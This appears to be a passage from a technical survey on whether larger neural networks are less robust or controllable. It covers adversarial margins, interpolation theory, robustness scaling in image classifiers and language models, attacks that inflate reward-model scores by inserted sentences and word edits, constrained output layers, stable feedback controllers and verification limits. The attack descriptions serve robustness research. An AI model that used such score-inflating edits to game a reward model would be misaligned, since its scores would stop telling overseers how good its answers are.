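For real-valued weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar bound only for the average gap between scores divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the average margin, so the margin could exceed the bound. On a real computer, though, each weight has finitely many possible values, so the theorem for finite sets applies. With 32 bits per weight, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is at most about $22p$.

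They tested the prediction on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 units per layer, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network to at least 99 per cent training accuracy and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With four layers on CIFAR-10, going from the narrowest to the widest network increases the number of weights from about 0.44 million to 18.9 million and raises $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ by a factor of 6.5. The average margin increased with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 showed the same pattern.

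The margin did not always grow with width. With eight layers on MNIST, it at first shrank as the networks became wider. Margins keep growing with further training, and the narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the widest had needed only two. When every network trained for seven passes, the margin increased with width throughout. In a separate test on artificial Gaussian data with a large spread, the margin eventually fell as width increased.

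These measurements are limited evidence against the claim that larger networks are necessarily less stable. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 50 per cent of new images correctly, far too few to be useful. Von Berg and colleagues estimated each margin by attacking the network with changes of length up to 2. The estimate is too high if the attack missed a smaller change that also alters the label. They recorded a margin of 2 whenever an attack failed, which can make the estimate too low.

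### The cost of fitting noise exactly

So far, extra parameters have made it easier to fit noise smoothly. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that fitting noise exactly harms worst-case accuracy, however many parameters the model has. They consider a smooth function $f^*$ of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and training labels equal to $f^*$ plus noise $\xi_i$. After training, an attacker may move each new input by up to $r$. If the model must fit every label to within $\delta$, then the best achievable worst-case squared error is of the order of

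$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of $f^*$ and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

No method can avoid the first two terms, which come from the attacker's ability to move the input and from the limited amount of data. The integral is the error added by fitting the noise. An attacker can move an input onto any training point within reach, where the model reproduces the noisy label, and will choose the point with the largest noise. Without an attacker, $r$ is zero and the integral disappears, so an exact fit can be as good on average as any other method, which is again benign overfitting.

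More data can therefore make things worse. Suppose 100 training examples lie at random between 0 and 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.01. About two examples are typically within reach. With 10,000 examples there are about 200, and the largest of 200 noise values is typically around three standard deviations. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size", and it appeared in their simulations. For the function $x + \cos 3x$ and an attack of size 0.1, they compared an ordinary smoothing method with a version that fits every example exactly:

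| Method | Worst-case error, 80 examples | Worst-case error, 300 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Exact fit | 1.233 | 2.246 |

They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the 300 training examples, its ordinary error on new cars rose by 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its worst-case error under attacks of size 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Worst-case error was lowest after about 20 passes, before ordinary error reached its minimum.

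A looser fit avoids the damage. If the tolerance $\delta$ is at least a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, the integral is no larger than the unavoidable terms. But the largest of $n$ noise values is also of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, so a model with this tolerance can leave almost all the noise unfitted.

Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterised networks that fit their training data are fundamentally incapable of robustness against such attacks. Their own theory implies that this is too strong for data with many inputs. If an attacker can change each of $d$ inputs by up to 0.1, they can reach at most a share $0.2^d$ of the unit cube of possible inputs. With 50,000 evenly spread examples, that share contains up to 2,000 examples for two inputs but only 0.005 on average for ten. The damage could still be serious for real data that cluster in a small part of the input space, a case their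 theorem does not cover.

Their result supports Yao's remark about "generalization gaps" better than it supports the trade-off with expressive power. The harm comes from fitting noise, which an expressive network can do but need not. Smoothness is not a complete remedy, since a smooth function that matches a wrong label is also wrong in a region around it. More, Das and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Order Matter* that a function that fits its data below the noise level has a larger error under attack on new examples than on its training examples, even if its Lipschitz constant is low. The law of robustness relates training error to steepness, and a model can keep both low and still be inaccurate on new inputs under attack.

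### When training settles on fragile networks

Besides noise, training itself can make a network fragile. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) found datasets for which a robust two-layer ReLU network exists but training leads to a fragile one. The inputs, each labelled 1 or −1, have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal to one another. The robust network has one unit per example, active only near that example. Changing its prediction on any example requires moving the input a distance proportional to $\sqrt d$, the same order as the distance between examples.

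The network is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems established where the weights go if training continues indefinitely after every example is classified correctly. Apart from an overall scale, the weights approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the total squared weight while every example keeps a score of at least 1 on the correct side. These conditions are the equivalent of a zero slope for a problem with constraints, so the point need not be a minimum, even locally. Vardi and colleagues proved that the network is fragile at every such point. For $m$ examples in balanced classes, there is a single vector, of length at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, that reverses the network's label for every example when it is subtracted from those labelled 1 and added to the others.

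A simplified network without biases shows why small weights can lead to fragility. Suppose there are 1,000 examples at exact right angles in 3,072 dimensions, 500 with each label. Let $P$ be the sum of the examples labelled 1 and $M$ the sum of the others. Two units are enough to classify all of them:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\frac{P\cdot x}{d}\Big) - \sigma\Big(\frac{M\cdot x}{d}\Big)$$

Each example contributes to one of the sums, so its score is exactly 1 or −1. But a small step against all the examples in $P$ and towards all those in $M$ adds up 1,000 small effects, so a step of length just over 1.75 is enough to reverse any label. In the robust network, the step must be longer than 13.8.

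| Network | Units | Total squared weight | Step needed to change a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared units | 2 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| One unit per example | 1,000 | about 2,000 | more than 13.8 |

The weights here are scaled to be as small as possible without changing the outputs. Sharing units among examples greatly reduces the total weight, but it creates a direction to which every example is sensitive.

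The theorem holds for any width, so adding units does not solve the problem. But it requires either that there are fewer examples than input dimensions or that only a few examples end up with the smallest allowed score. In experiments with much larger datasets, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of change still reversed almost all the labels.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the limit on the number of examples. In their setting, the data form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and all the examples in a cluster have the same label. They proved that gradient flow produces a two-layer network that is accurate on new data, even if it has many more parameters than there are training examples. But a change much smaller than the distance between clusters can flip the label it predicts for a new input, although a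 robust network exists. The change depends only on the distribution of the data, so the same change works for different inputs and different trained networks.

Of all the results on overparameterised networks, these two best support the trade-off. They prove that training can miss the better functions that a large network can compute, even when the data contain no noise. However, they do not link fragility to expressive power, since the guaranteed fragility is the same at every width. Any architecture with enough units can also represent the robust network, so another training method might find it.

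## Robustness measured as networks grow

A large network can compute both stable and fragile functions, and we can learn only by measuring which kind training usually produces. In most studies of image networks, failures become rarer as the networks grow. Results for language models are mixed, and for both kinds of network the training method often matters more than size.

Nearly all of these studies use the number of parameters as a proxy for expressive power. It is a loose proxy, because parameters can go unused and networks with the same architecture can end up with very different numbers of linear regions. Developers also tend to train larger models on more data and with newer methods, so size, data or methods could explain why one model is more robust than another. Von Berg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by varying only the size of their networks. They found that margins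 mostly grew with width, but their datasets were small.

Robust accuracy, a common measure for classifiers, is the share of test inputs that a network still labels correctly after an attacker has changed each one by up to $\delta$. Every other input is either an error or within $\delta$ of one, so failure density is 100 per cent minus robust accuracy. Because an attack can miss some errors, measurements give only a lower limit on failure density.

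### Images under deliberate attack

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images, the standard defence. They compared a standard network with one ten times as wide on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

| Training | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Failure density, at least |
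|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 79.4% | 43.7% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial | Wide | 87.3% | 45.8% | 54.2% |

With ordinary training, almost every image was close to an error, much as Yao describes, but this was just as true of the smaller network. Adversarial training reduced the failure density by more than 40 percentage points at either width, while widening the network reduced it by less than three. The wide network's main advantage was that it lost less accuracy on unaltered images when trained adversarially. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every image the same label after adversarial training, whereas larger ones became robust. Resisting attacks seems to take more expressive power than classifying unaltered images.

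*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74 per cent robust accuracy on this CIFAR-10 test, the best result up to that time. Failure density was therefore still at least 26 per cent, although ordinary classifiers made almost no errors on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on large sets of synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. Robust accuracy rose slowly with both network size and the amount of data, and the formulas predict that it will level off near 90 per cent. The limit is partly due to the test, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class and fool people too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), which used larger photographs, also found that larger networks were generally more robust.

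These results are about networks trained to resist one kind of change. They don't show that larger networks become robust without such training or resist other kinds of change.

### Images under broader changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested larger, visible changes that leave an image recognisable. They compared 36 existing classifiers that had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

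For each change, they calculated the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong once the change is made. They then averaged over six categories: random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness; two types of geometric mask laid over the image; manipulations involving objects from another dataset; corruptions such as blur; and artistic renditions of the same classes. The average success rate, in per cent, followed

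$$A \approx 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} p,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore went with a drop of about 13 percentage points. The formula gives 42 per cent for a network with 25.6 million parameters and 20 per cent for one with 1.14 billion. It cannot hold indefinitely, since it would fall below zero at about 35 billion parameters.

Larger models in the sample had usually seen more images, with a correlation of 0.59 between the logarithms of model size and number of images. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in size was still associated with a drop of 12.5 points, compared with only 0.5 for a tenfold increase in data. The amount of data therefore does not explain the trend, but other differences between the models might. Swinv2-L, a classifier with 198 million parameters, had an average success rate of 16.8 per cent,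 while the formula for size predicts 30, a gap as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. The best-controlled comparison is within the DINOv2 family, whose four models were trained on the same 142 million images. The larger models in this family were also more robust, and the largest had the lowest success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3 per cent.

Training had a large effect in another experiment with one type of mask. An ordinary ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was very vulnerable even to a faint mask. After further training on masked images, the same architecture recognised them almost as well as people did, but this robustness did not extend to masks in new colours.

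None of these attacks used a network's gradients to search for the worst nearby input. The study is good evidence that larger classifiers are more robust to a range of visible changes, but it does not show the smallest change that would make them misclassify an input.

### Width and depth

Parameter counts also leave out a network's shape, including its width. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined adversarial training with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. At the same penalty strength, wider networks had better ordinary accuracy but less stable predictions, and the loss of stability can outweigh the gain in accuracy. However, Wu and colleagues concluded that wider networks need a stronger penalty to reach their full robustness, and that developers make a mistake when they choose the penalty strength on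 a small network and reuse it on a large one.

The effect of depth depends on the initial weights. *Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies the average sensitivity of networks to small random changes. It proves that extra width improves robustness in overparameterised networks but harms it in underparameterised ones. For networks whose weights barely change during training, extra depth improves robustness with one common choice of initial weights and harms it with two others. A deep network and a wide one with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in robustness, and a single trend line of robustness against size averages over such differences.

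### Language models

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that larger language models are more robust. They study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Their theorem is about a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which has to predict a number from $d$ inputs. Suppose the tasks it meets can differ from the expected ones by a distance of up to $\rho$ between probability distributions. The theorem states that its worst expected error is at most

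$$E_0 + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + \text{terms of order } \frac1N.$$

Here $E_0$ is the error without any shift, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ is the size of each attention head (a part of the model that compares different positions in the prompt). For a fixed tolerance, the shift the model can withstand would then grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt m$.

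However, Zhang and colleagues assume the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ in their proof. The lemma they cite for it limits the model's sensitivity, but the limit does not contain $m$. Another lemma states that the fully trained model performs ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula does not contain $m$ either. Two fully trained models with different head sizes would then make the same predictions and be equally robust, even though the theorem gives them different bounds.

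Their comparison of 21 real models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, is separate from the theorem. Each model had to label requests as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some of them with the wrong label. The measure of robustness was the largest share of wrong labels at which the model remained at least 70 per cent accurate, averaged over three runs. Many models never reached 70 per cent even with correct labels. For those that did, the results with four examples were:

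| Family | Parameters, in billions | Share of wrong labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 0.37, 0.40, 0.60, 0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 0.11, 0.26, 0.59, 1.3 | 0.13, 0.27, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Pythia | 1.4, 6.9 | 0.31, 0.22 |

Robustness often increased with size, but in every family the largest model tolerated fewer wrong labels than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that depth explains the result for Qwen, since the 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers and the 7-billion-parameter model has only 28. Robustness showed no clear pattern with width. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters have the same number of layers and the same head size, so the larger one must be wider elsewhere. The larger model tolerated more wrong labels with four examples (0.57 compared with 0.40) but fewer with eight (0.47 compared with 0.51).

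The measure is also hard to interpret. It depends heavily on ordinary accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 21 models. The larger Pythia model was only 71 per cent accurate with correct labels, so it had almost no room to get worse. If 60 per cent of the labels are wrong, a model that learns only from the examples should learn the rule backwards. A model that remains accurate is relying on what it learned before seeing the examples, and one that ignored the examples could look perfectly robust.

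Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, provide a comparison with fewer differences in training. They tested three sizes of a reward model, which scores the quality of a chatbot's answers, all from the same developer and trained on 26 million pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. In one attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted a success if the score rose at all. In the others, they edited a bad answer up to 512 times, trying to raise its score above that of a good one:

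| Parameters | Inserted sentence | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.46% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.56% | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion | 2.01% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The inserted sentence succeeded about four times as often against the largest model as against the smallest, though even a trivial rise in the score could count as a success. Against the other attacks, the middle model was the most robust, and the smallest and largest were about equally vulnerable. These differences are hard to attribute to size because there were only three models and the largest started from an older base model than the others.

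Training made a bigger difference than size here too. Tamber and colleagues trained another reward model, with 3 billion parameters, not to raise its score when someone inserts a sentence. The attack's success rate fell from 2.33 to 0.03 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed about the same. They also found that a weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. Attacks on one search-engine model they had trained against character and word edits succeeded 9 per cent of the time with a small search budget, but 78 per cent with a larger one.

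Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) also reach a mixed conclusion in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Without defensive training, larger language models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. For a model of fixed size, extra computing power currently helps the attacker more than the defender. But larger models gained more from additional defensive training, so increasing model size might eventually favour the defender, though this is an extrapolation from the models they tested.

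### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A language model can also fail without any attacker, by giving a false answer when it could have admitted that it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 open-ended questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}},$$

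where the denominator includes questions that the model declines to answer. Suppose a model answers 1,800 questions correctly and 300 wrongly, and declines the other 900. Its rate is $300/1{,}200$, or 25 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all its responses are false. A model that never declines has a rate of 100 per cent even if it makes only one mistake.

The rates of leading models differ widely. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.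 Earlier in the year, the rate fell by 38 percentage points between two versions of Google's Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

Such differences among highly capable models suggest that training has a large influence on whether a model guesses. The developers don't publish parameter counts for these models, so the figures can't show whether the rate changes with size. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1 per cent. But a model can get a low rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few, so this result doesn't make MiniCPM5-1B the most reliable source of answers. The test also doesn't measure whether small changes to a question would produce a wrong answer.

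### When conditions change

The opposing view is that extra capacity lets a model fit accidental patterns in its training data, which then fail when conditions change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models are therefore safer in fields such as medicine and finance, where the patterns shift over time. In one test, Lukas trained two models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. One was a neural network that used all the available numerical data, and the other was logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, with nine inputs chosen by experts. The scores below are the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5:

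| Period | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014, used for training | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.740 | 0.716 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.760 | 0.739 |

Lukas considers this a result in favor of the simple model because its score hardly changed. But the neural network scored better in every period, including the two after the training period. The large drop in the network's score shows that its training score was a poor guide to later performance, which is a danger if nobody tests it again. Some of that drop may reflect overfitting rather than changing conditions, and the two models had different inputs.

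A test on 1.35 million loans supports Lukas better. A transformer trained on loans from 2011 and 2012 scored 0.720 on that period and 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. Logistic regression with eight inputs improved over the same time, and Lukas's figures imply that it scored at least 0.694 on the later loans. The simpler model was therefore slightly better here after conditions had changed.

Lukas also compared simple and complex models in 15 fields, using published results and new tests. Lukas reports that a checklist of conditions, such as stability over time, matched the better type of model in 13 of them. In stable fields, "better" meant having better results, but in fields with changing conditions, the simple model could win by losing less accuracy, even if it remained less accurate. One tie, in predicting whether offenders would reoffend, counted as a win for the simple model.

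Lukas measures complexity by the number of independent quantities needed to describe a model's main behaviour, and notes that a model with a billion parameters can be simple in this sense. The argument, even if correct, is therefore not about parameter counts. In a simulation where extra capacity reduced robustness, "capacity" meant the number of misleading inputs the model could use. Adding units to a network while keeping its inputs the same would be a different experiment.

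## What dependable control means and what limits it

The studies of robustness measured how often networks fail, but a low failure rate on a test set is not a guarantee. "Control" also has at least four meanings, and expressive power affects each of them differently:

| Meaning of control | Question | Effect of more expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Can some input produce the output we want? | Can bring more outputs within reach |
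| Limits built into the design | Does the network obey the limit whatever its weights? | Leaves the guarantee intact and can improve performance within it |
| Limits checked after training | Can someone prove that the finished network obeys the limit? | Can make the proof much slower |
| Limits instilled by training | Has training made violations rare? | Can help or harm, and gives no guarantee |

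### Reaching a desired output

In control theory, a system is controllable if the right inputs can bring it to any desired state. For a network, the corresponding question is which outputs it can produce. If two outputs depend on a single hidden ReLU unit, they lie on one half-line in the plane, so the network cannot produce most pairs of values. With two inputs and four hidden units, a network can copy both inputs to its outputs and so produce every pair.

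More expressive power can therefore mean more control in this sense. But if an operator can steer a network to every output, so can an attacker, and some outputs may be harmful. A network that always gives the same safe answer stays within every safety limit, but nobody can steer it. A useful compromise is a network that can reach every permitted output and no others.

### Limits built into the design

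The network for the drug pump needs only one more unit to keep every dose within the limit of 0.9. If $f(x)$ is the dose it proposes, the pump can deliver

$$f(x) - \sigma\big(f(x) - 0.9\big),$$

which equals $f(x)$ up to 0.9 and stays at 0.9 beyond that. For the tent network, this replaces the kink at the peak with two new ones, at 0.45 and 0.55. The safer network has more kinks than the original.

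*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) extends this idea to limits that involve several outputs and change with the input. For a single limit $a(x)\cdot y \le b(x)$ on the output $y$, the method works as follows.

1. An ordinary network proposes an output $f(x)$.
2. A final layer computes the violation, $v = a(x)\cdot f(x) - b(x)$.
3. If $v$ is zero or negative, the layer leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts $v\,a(x)/\|a(x)\|^2$, which brings the output exactly to the limit.

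In their example, the first output must be at least $x$ times the second. At $x = 1$, the network's uncorrected output is (3, 5), which violates the limit by 2. Here $a = (-1, 1)$ and $\|a\|^2 = 2$, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4). For several limits, a similar formula corrects all the violations at once without affecting the limits that the output already meets.

The network is still universal after the correction. Suppose a target function obeys the limit and the proposed output is within $e$ of the target. The violation is then at most $\|a\|e$, so the correction moves the output by at most $e$, and the result is within $2e$ of the target. With several limits, the factor can be larger than 2, but it stays bounded. Min and Azizan conclude that these networks can approximate every continuous function that obeys the limits, while no setting of the weights can make a network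 violate them.

This is a direct counterexample to the idea that universal expressive power rules out guarantees, but it covers only certain kinds of limit. The limits must be linear in the outputs, each input must have at least one set of output values that satisfies them all, and there can be no more independent limits than outputs. Other convex limits require an optimisation solver in place of the formula. Someone also has to write the limit down, which is easy for a maximum dose and much harder for a rule against dangerous advice.

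### Limits instilled by training

A common alternative is to penalise violations during training. Min and Azizan compared the two methods on small networks with 200 units per hidden layer. In one task, the networks learned a curve that had to avoid certain regions for inputs between −2 and 2, but the 50 training examples covered only −1.2 to 1.2. In the other, they steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles:

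| Method | Curve: mean squared error | Curve: largest violation | Vehicle: cost | Vehicle: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.85 | 3.16 | 422 | 157.6 |
| Penalty for violations | 2.36 | 3.70 | 480 | 6.9 |
| Built-in limit | 0.16 | 0 | 519 | 0 |

In the curve task, the penalty applied only at the training examples, so it had no direct effect on inputs beyond 1.2. The built-in limit applied everywhere and supplied information about the curve where there were no examples.

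The vehicle had to obey a rule stricter than avoiding a collision. If $h$ is a measure of safety, such as the distance to an obstacle, then $h$ may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to $h$. With a factor of 1 per second, the vehicle can approach a wall at up to 3 metres per second from 3 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, so it never hits the wall. The penalty greatly reduced violations of this rule but did not eliminate them. Obeying the rule fully resulted in a cost 8 per cent higher than the penalty method's, but 45 per cent lower than that of a conventional controller that also obeyed it.

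Larger networks could reduce such a penalty further on the training examples, but they could also behave in more ways on other inputs. Adversarial training has the same weakness, since it made errors in image classifiers rarer but did not eliminate them.

### Stability in a feedback loop

A limit on each output may not be enough when a controller's actions affect its later inputs. Suppose the state $x$ of a machine follows

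$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_{t-1} + w_t,$$

where $u$ is the controller's action and $w$ is an outside disturbance. Without any action, the effect of a disturbance halves at each step. If the controller learns the rule $u_t = 0.6\,x_t$, the factor becomes 1.1 instead, and a single disturbance of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 steps.

*Neural System Level Synthesis* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) avoids this by giving the network the disturbance instead of the state. The controller predicts the next state from a model of the machine, then subtracts the prediction from the state it observes to get the disturbance. The network, $M$, turns the sequence of disturbances into actions, which the controller adds to those of a simple base controller that already keeps the machine stable. $M$ must itself be stable, which means roughly that if the disturbances die away, so do its actions.

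The machine above needs no base controller, so suppose $M$ multiplies the disturbance by $m$. After a disturbance of 1, the next state is $0.5 + m$, and the state then halves at every step. This is true for every $m$, because the controller never reacts to the effects of its own actions. With $m = 1{,}000$, the state jumps to 1,000.5 before it dies away, so a stable controller can still be dangerous.

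Furieri and colleagues proved that every stable $M$ keeps the whole loop stable. If the base controller's response is also stable, every stabilising controller corresponds to some $M$. A more expressive $M$ can therefore reach more of the good controllers without adding any unstable ones. In practice, they use a kind of recurrent network that covers a rich class of stable $M$ and remains stable for any setting of its weights.

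The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine. If the true factor is 0.6 and the controller assumes 0.5, the calculated disturbance contains a little of the previous state, and the feedback returns. The loop is then stable only for $m$ between −10 and 4.

Choosing a simpler controller is not a reliable way to avoid bad behaviour. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, trained a deep network to balance a simulated pendulum, then fitted a small network and short formulas to its behaviour. They also tested a formula from earlier work. All the controllers did about equally well in the simulator used for training, but not when the simulator calculated the motion by a slightly different numerical method. The best possible score is 0:

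| Controller | Original simulator | Different numerical method |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Fitted formula | −165 | −659 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 |

Cyranka and colleagues then searched for starting positions from which the pendulum never settled upright. They found more for the formulas than for the networks. They also proved, with computer assistance, that the formula from earlier work can leave the pendulum swinging forever under some simulator settings.

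They infer that robustness increases with the number of parameters. That conclusion is too broad to draw from two simple tasks, especially since the simple controllers were approximations of a deep one. The deep network also had bad trajectories. In the second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the worst trajectory they found for the deep network under one simulator setting had a penalty of about 396,000, compared with 11,000 for the formula.

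### Checking a trained network

If a limit is not part of the design, it may still be possible to prove that a finished network obeys it. In ReLU networks, kinks make the proof harder. A unit is linear on either side of its kink, so a checker can treat it as a simple equation when all the inputs under examination lie on one side. If they lie on both sides, the checker may have to consider two cases.

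For example, suppose we want to prove that the tent's output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0.2 and 0.8. Only the unit with its kink at ½ is undecided. The output is $2x$ below ½ and $2-2x$ above it, so it is at most 1 in both cases. With ten tents in a row and inputs from 0 to 1, each tent has one undecided unit, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases, each corresponding to a real linear piece of the function. A cleverer proof needs only two cases. It shows that one tent maps every number between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range, and applies this fact ten times.

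*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the worst case, $n$ undecided units lead to $2^n$ cases.

Reluplex, a method by Katz and colleagues, postpones these choices. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and allows their values to violate the ReLU function while it solves the linear equations. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only when repairs are not enough. The researchers used it to prove several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network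 has 300 ReLU units, so checking every case separately could have required about $10^{90}$ calculations. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on verifying convolutional networks, also notes that splitting is often unnecessary.

Greater expressive power can increase the computation a proof needs in the worst case. This does not make large networks unsafe. Two networks of the same size can also differ greatly in how many units are undecided, and a unit whose kink lies outside the inputs of interest adds no cases to the proof.

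### What convex relaxations can certify

To avoid splitting, many checkers replace each undecided unit with a set of linear inequalities, called a convex relaxation. For a ReLU unit with an input $z$ between −1 and 1, the tightest relaxation of that unit alone is the triangle

$$\sigma(z) \ge 0, \qquad \sigma(z) \ge z, \qquad \sigma(z) \le \frac{z+1}{2}.$$

The calculation is fast and never misses a violation, but it can raise false alarms. Take the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as $x_2 + \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$. Its true maximum is 1. The triangle gives

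$$x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \le 1.5.$$

With this bound, the checker can certify the network if the safety limit is 2, but not if the limit is 1.2, even though the network is safe in both cases.

Redesigning the network does not fully solve the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) concludes that relaxations of single units do not fundamentally limit which functions of one input a checker can bound exactly, but do limit which functions of two inputs it can, because no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers can be bounded exactly this way. This is consistent with the theorem that interval arithmetic can certify suitable networks, because that theorem allows a small error.

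A relaxation can also consider several units together. In the example, it can use the fact that $\sigma(x_1 - x_2)$ is at most $1 - x_2$, which gives the correct maximum of 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that relaxations of this kind cannot be exact for every ReLU network, even if the checker considers all the units in a layer together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev have since formalised all their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

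In one of their examples, the first part of a network maps a square of inputs to a set that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), the point halfway between them. The relaxation replaces this set with a convex one, which must also contain (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first part can produce. The relaxation therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0. Multiplying the final weights by a million makes the error in this bound a million times larger.

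Relaxing several layers together does not help in general, because an engineer can separate the two parts with enough layers that pass their input through unchanged. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact. Similar limits apply to smooth activation functions such as tanh, so kinks are not the only cause.

Mao and colleagues also proved that any function a ReLU network can compute can be computed by some network that their strongest single-layer relaxation bounds exactly. However, constructing that network uses the exact bounds, so the construction can't be used to find them. A practical checker can instead combine relaxation with splitting, which divides undecided units into cases until the bounds are exact. In their comparison, relaxations that consider several units together never need more cases than relaxations of single units. Exact proofs are therefore still possible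 despite the limit on relaxations, but they require more computation.

### Rice's theorem

Verifying a ReLU network can take impractically long, but for some programs no checker can be sure of finishing. Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates this with a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe.

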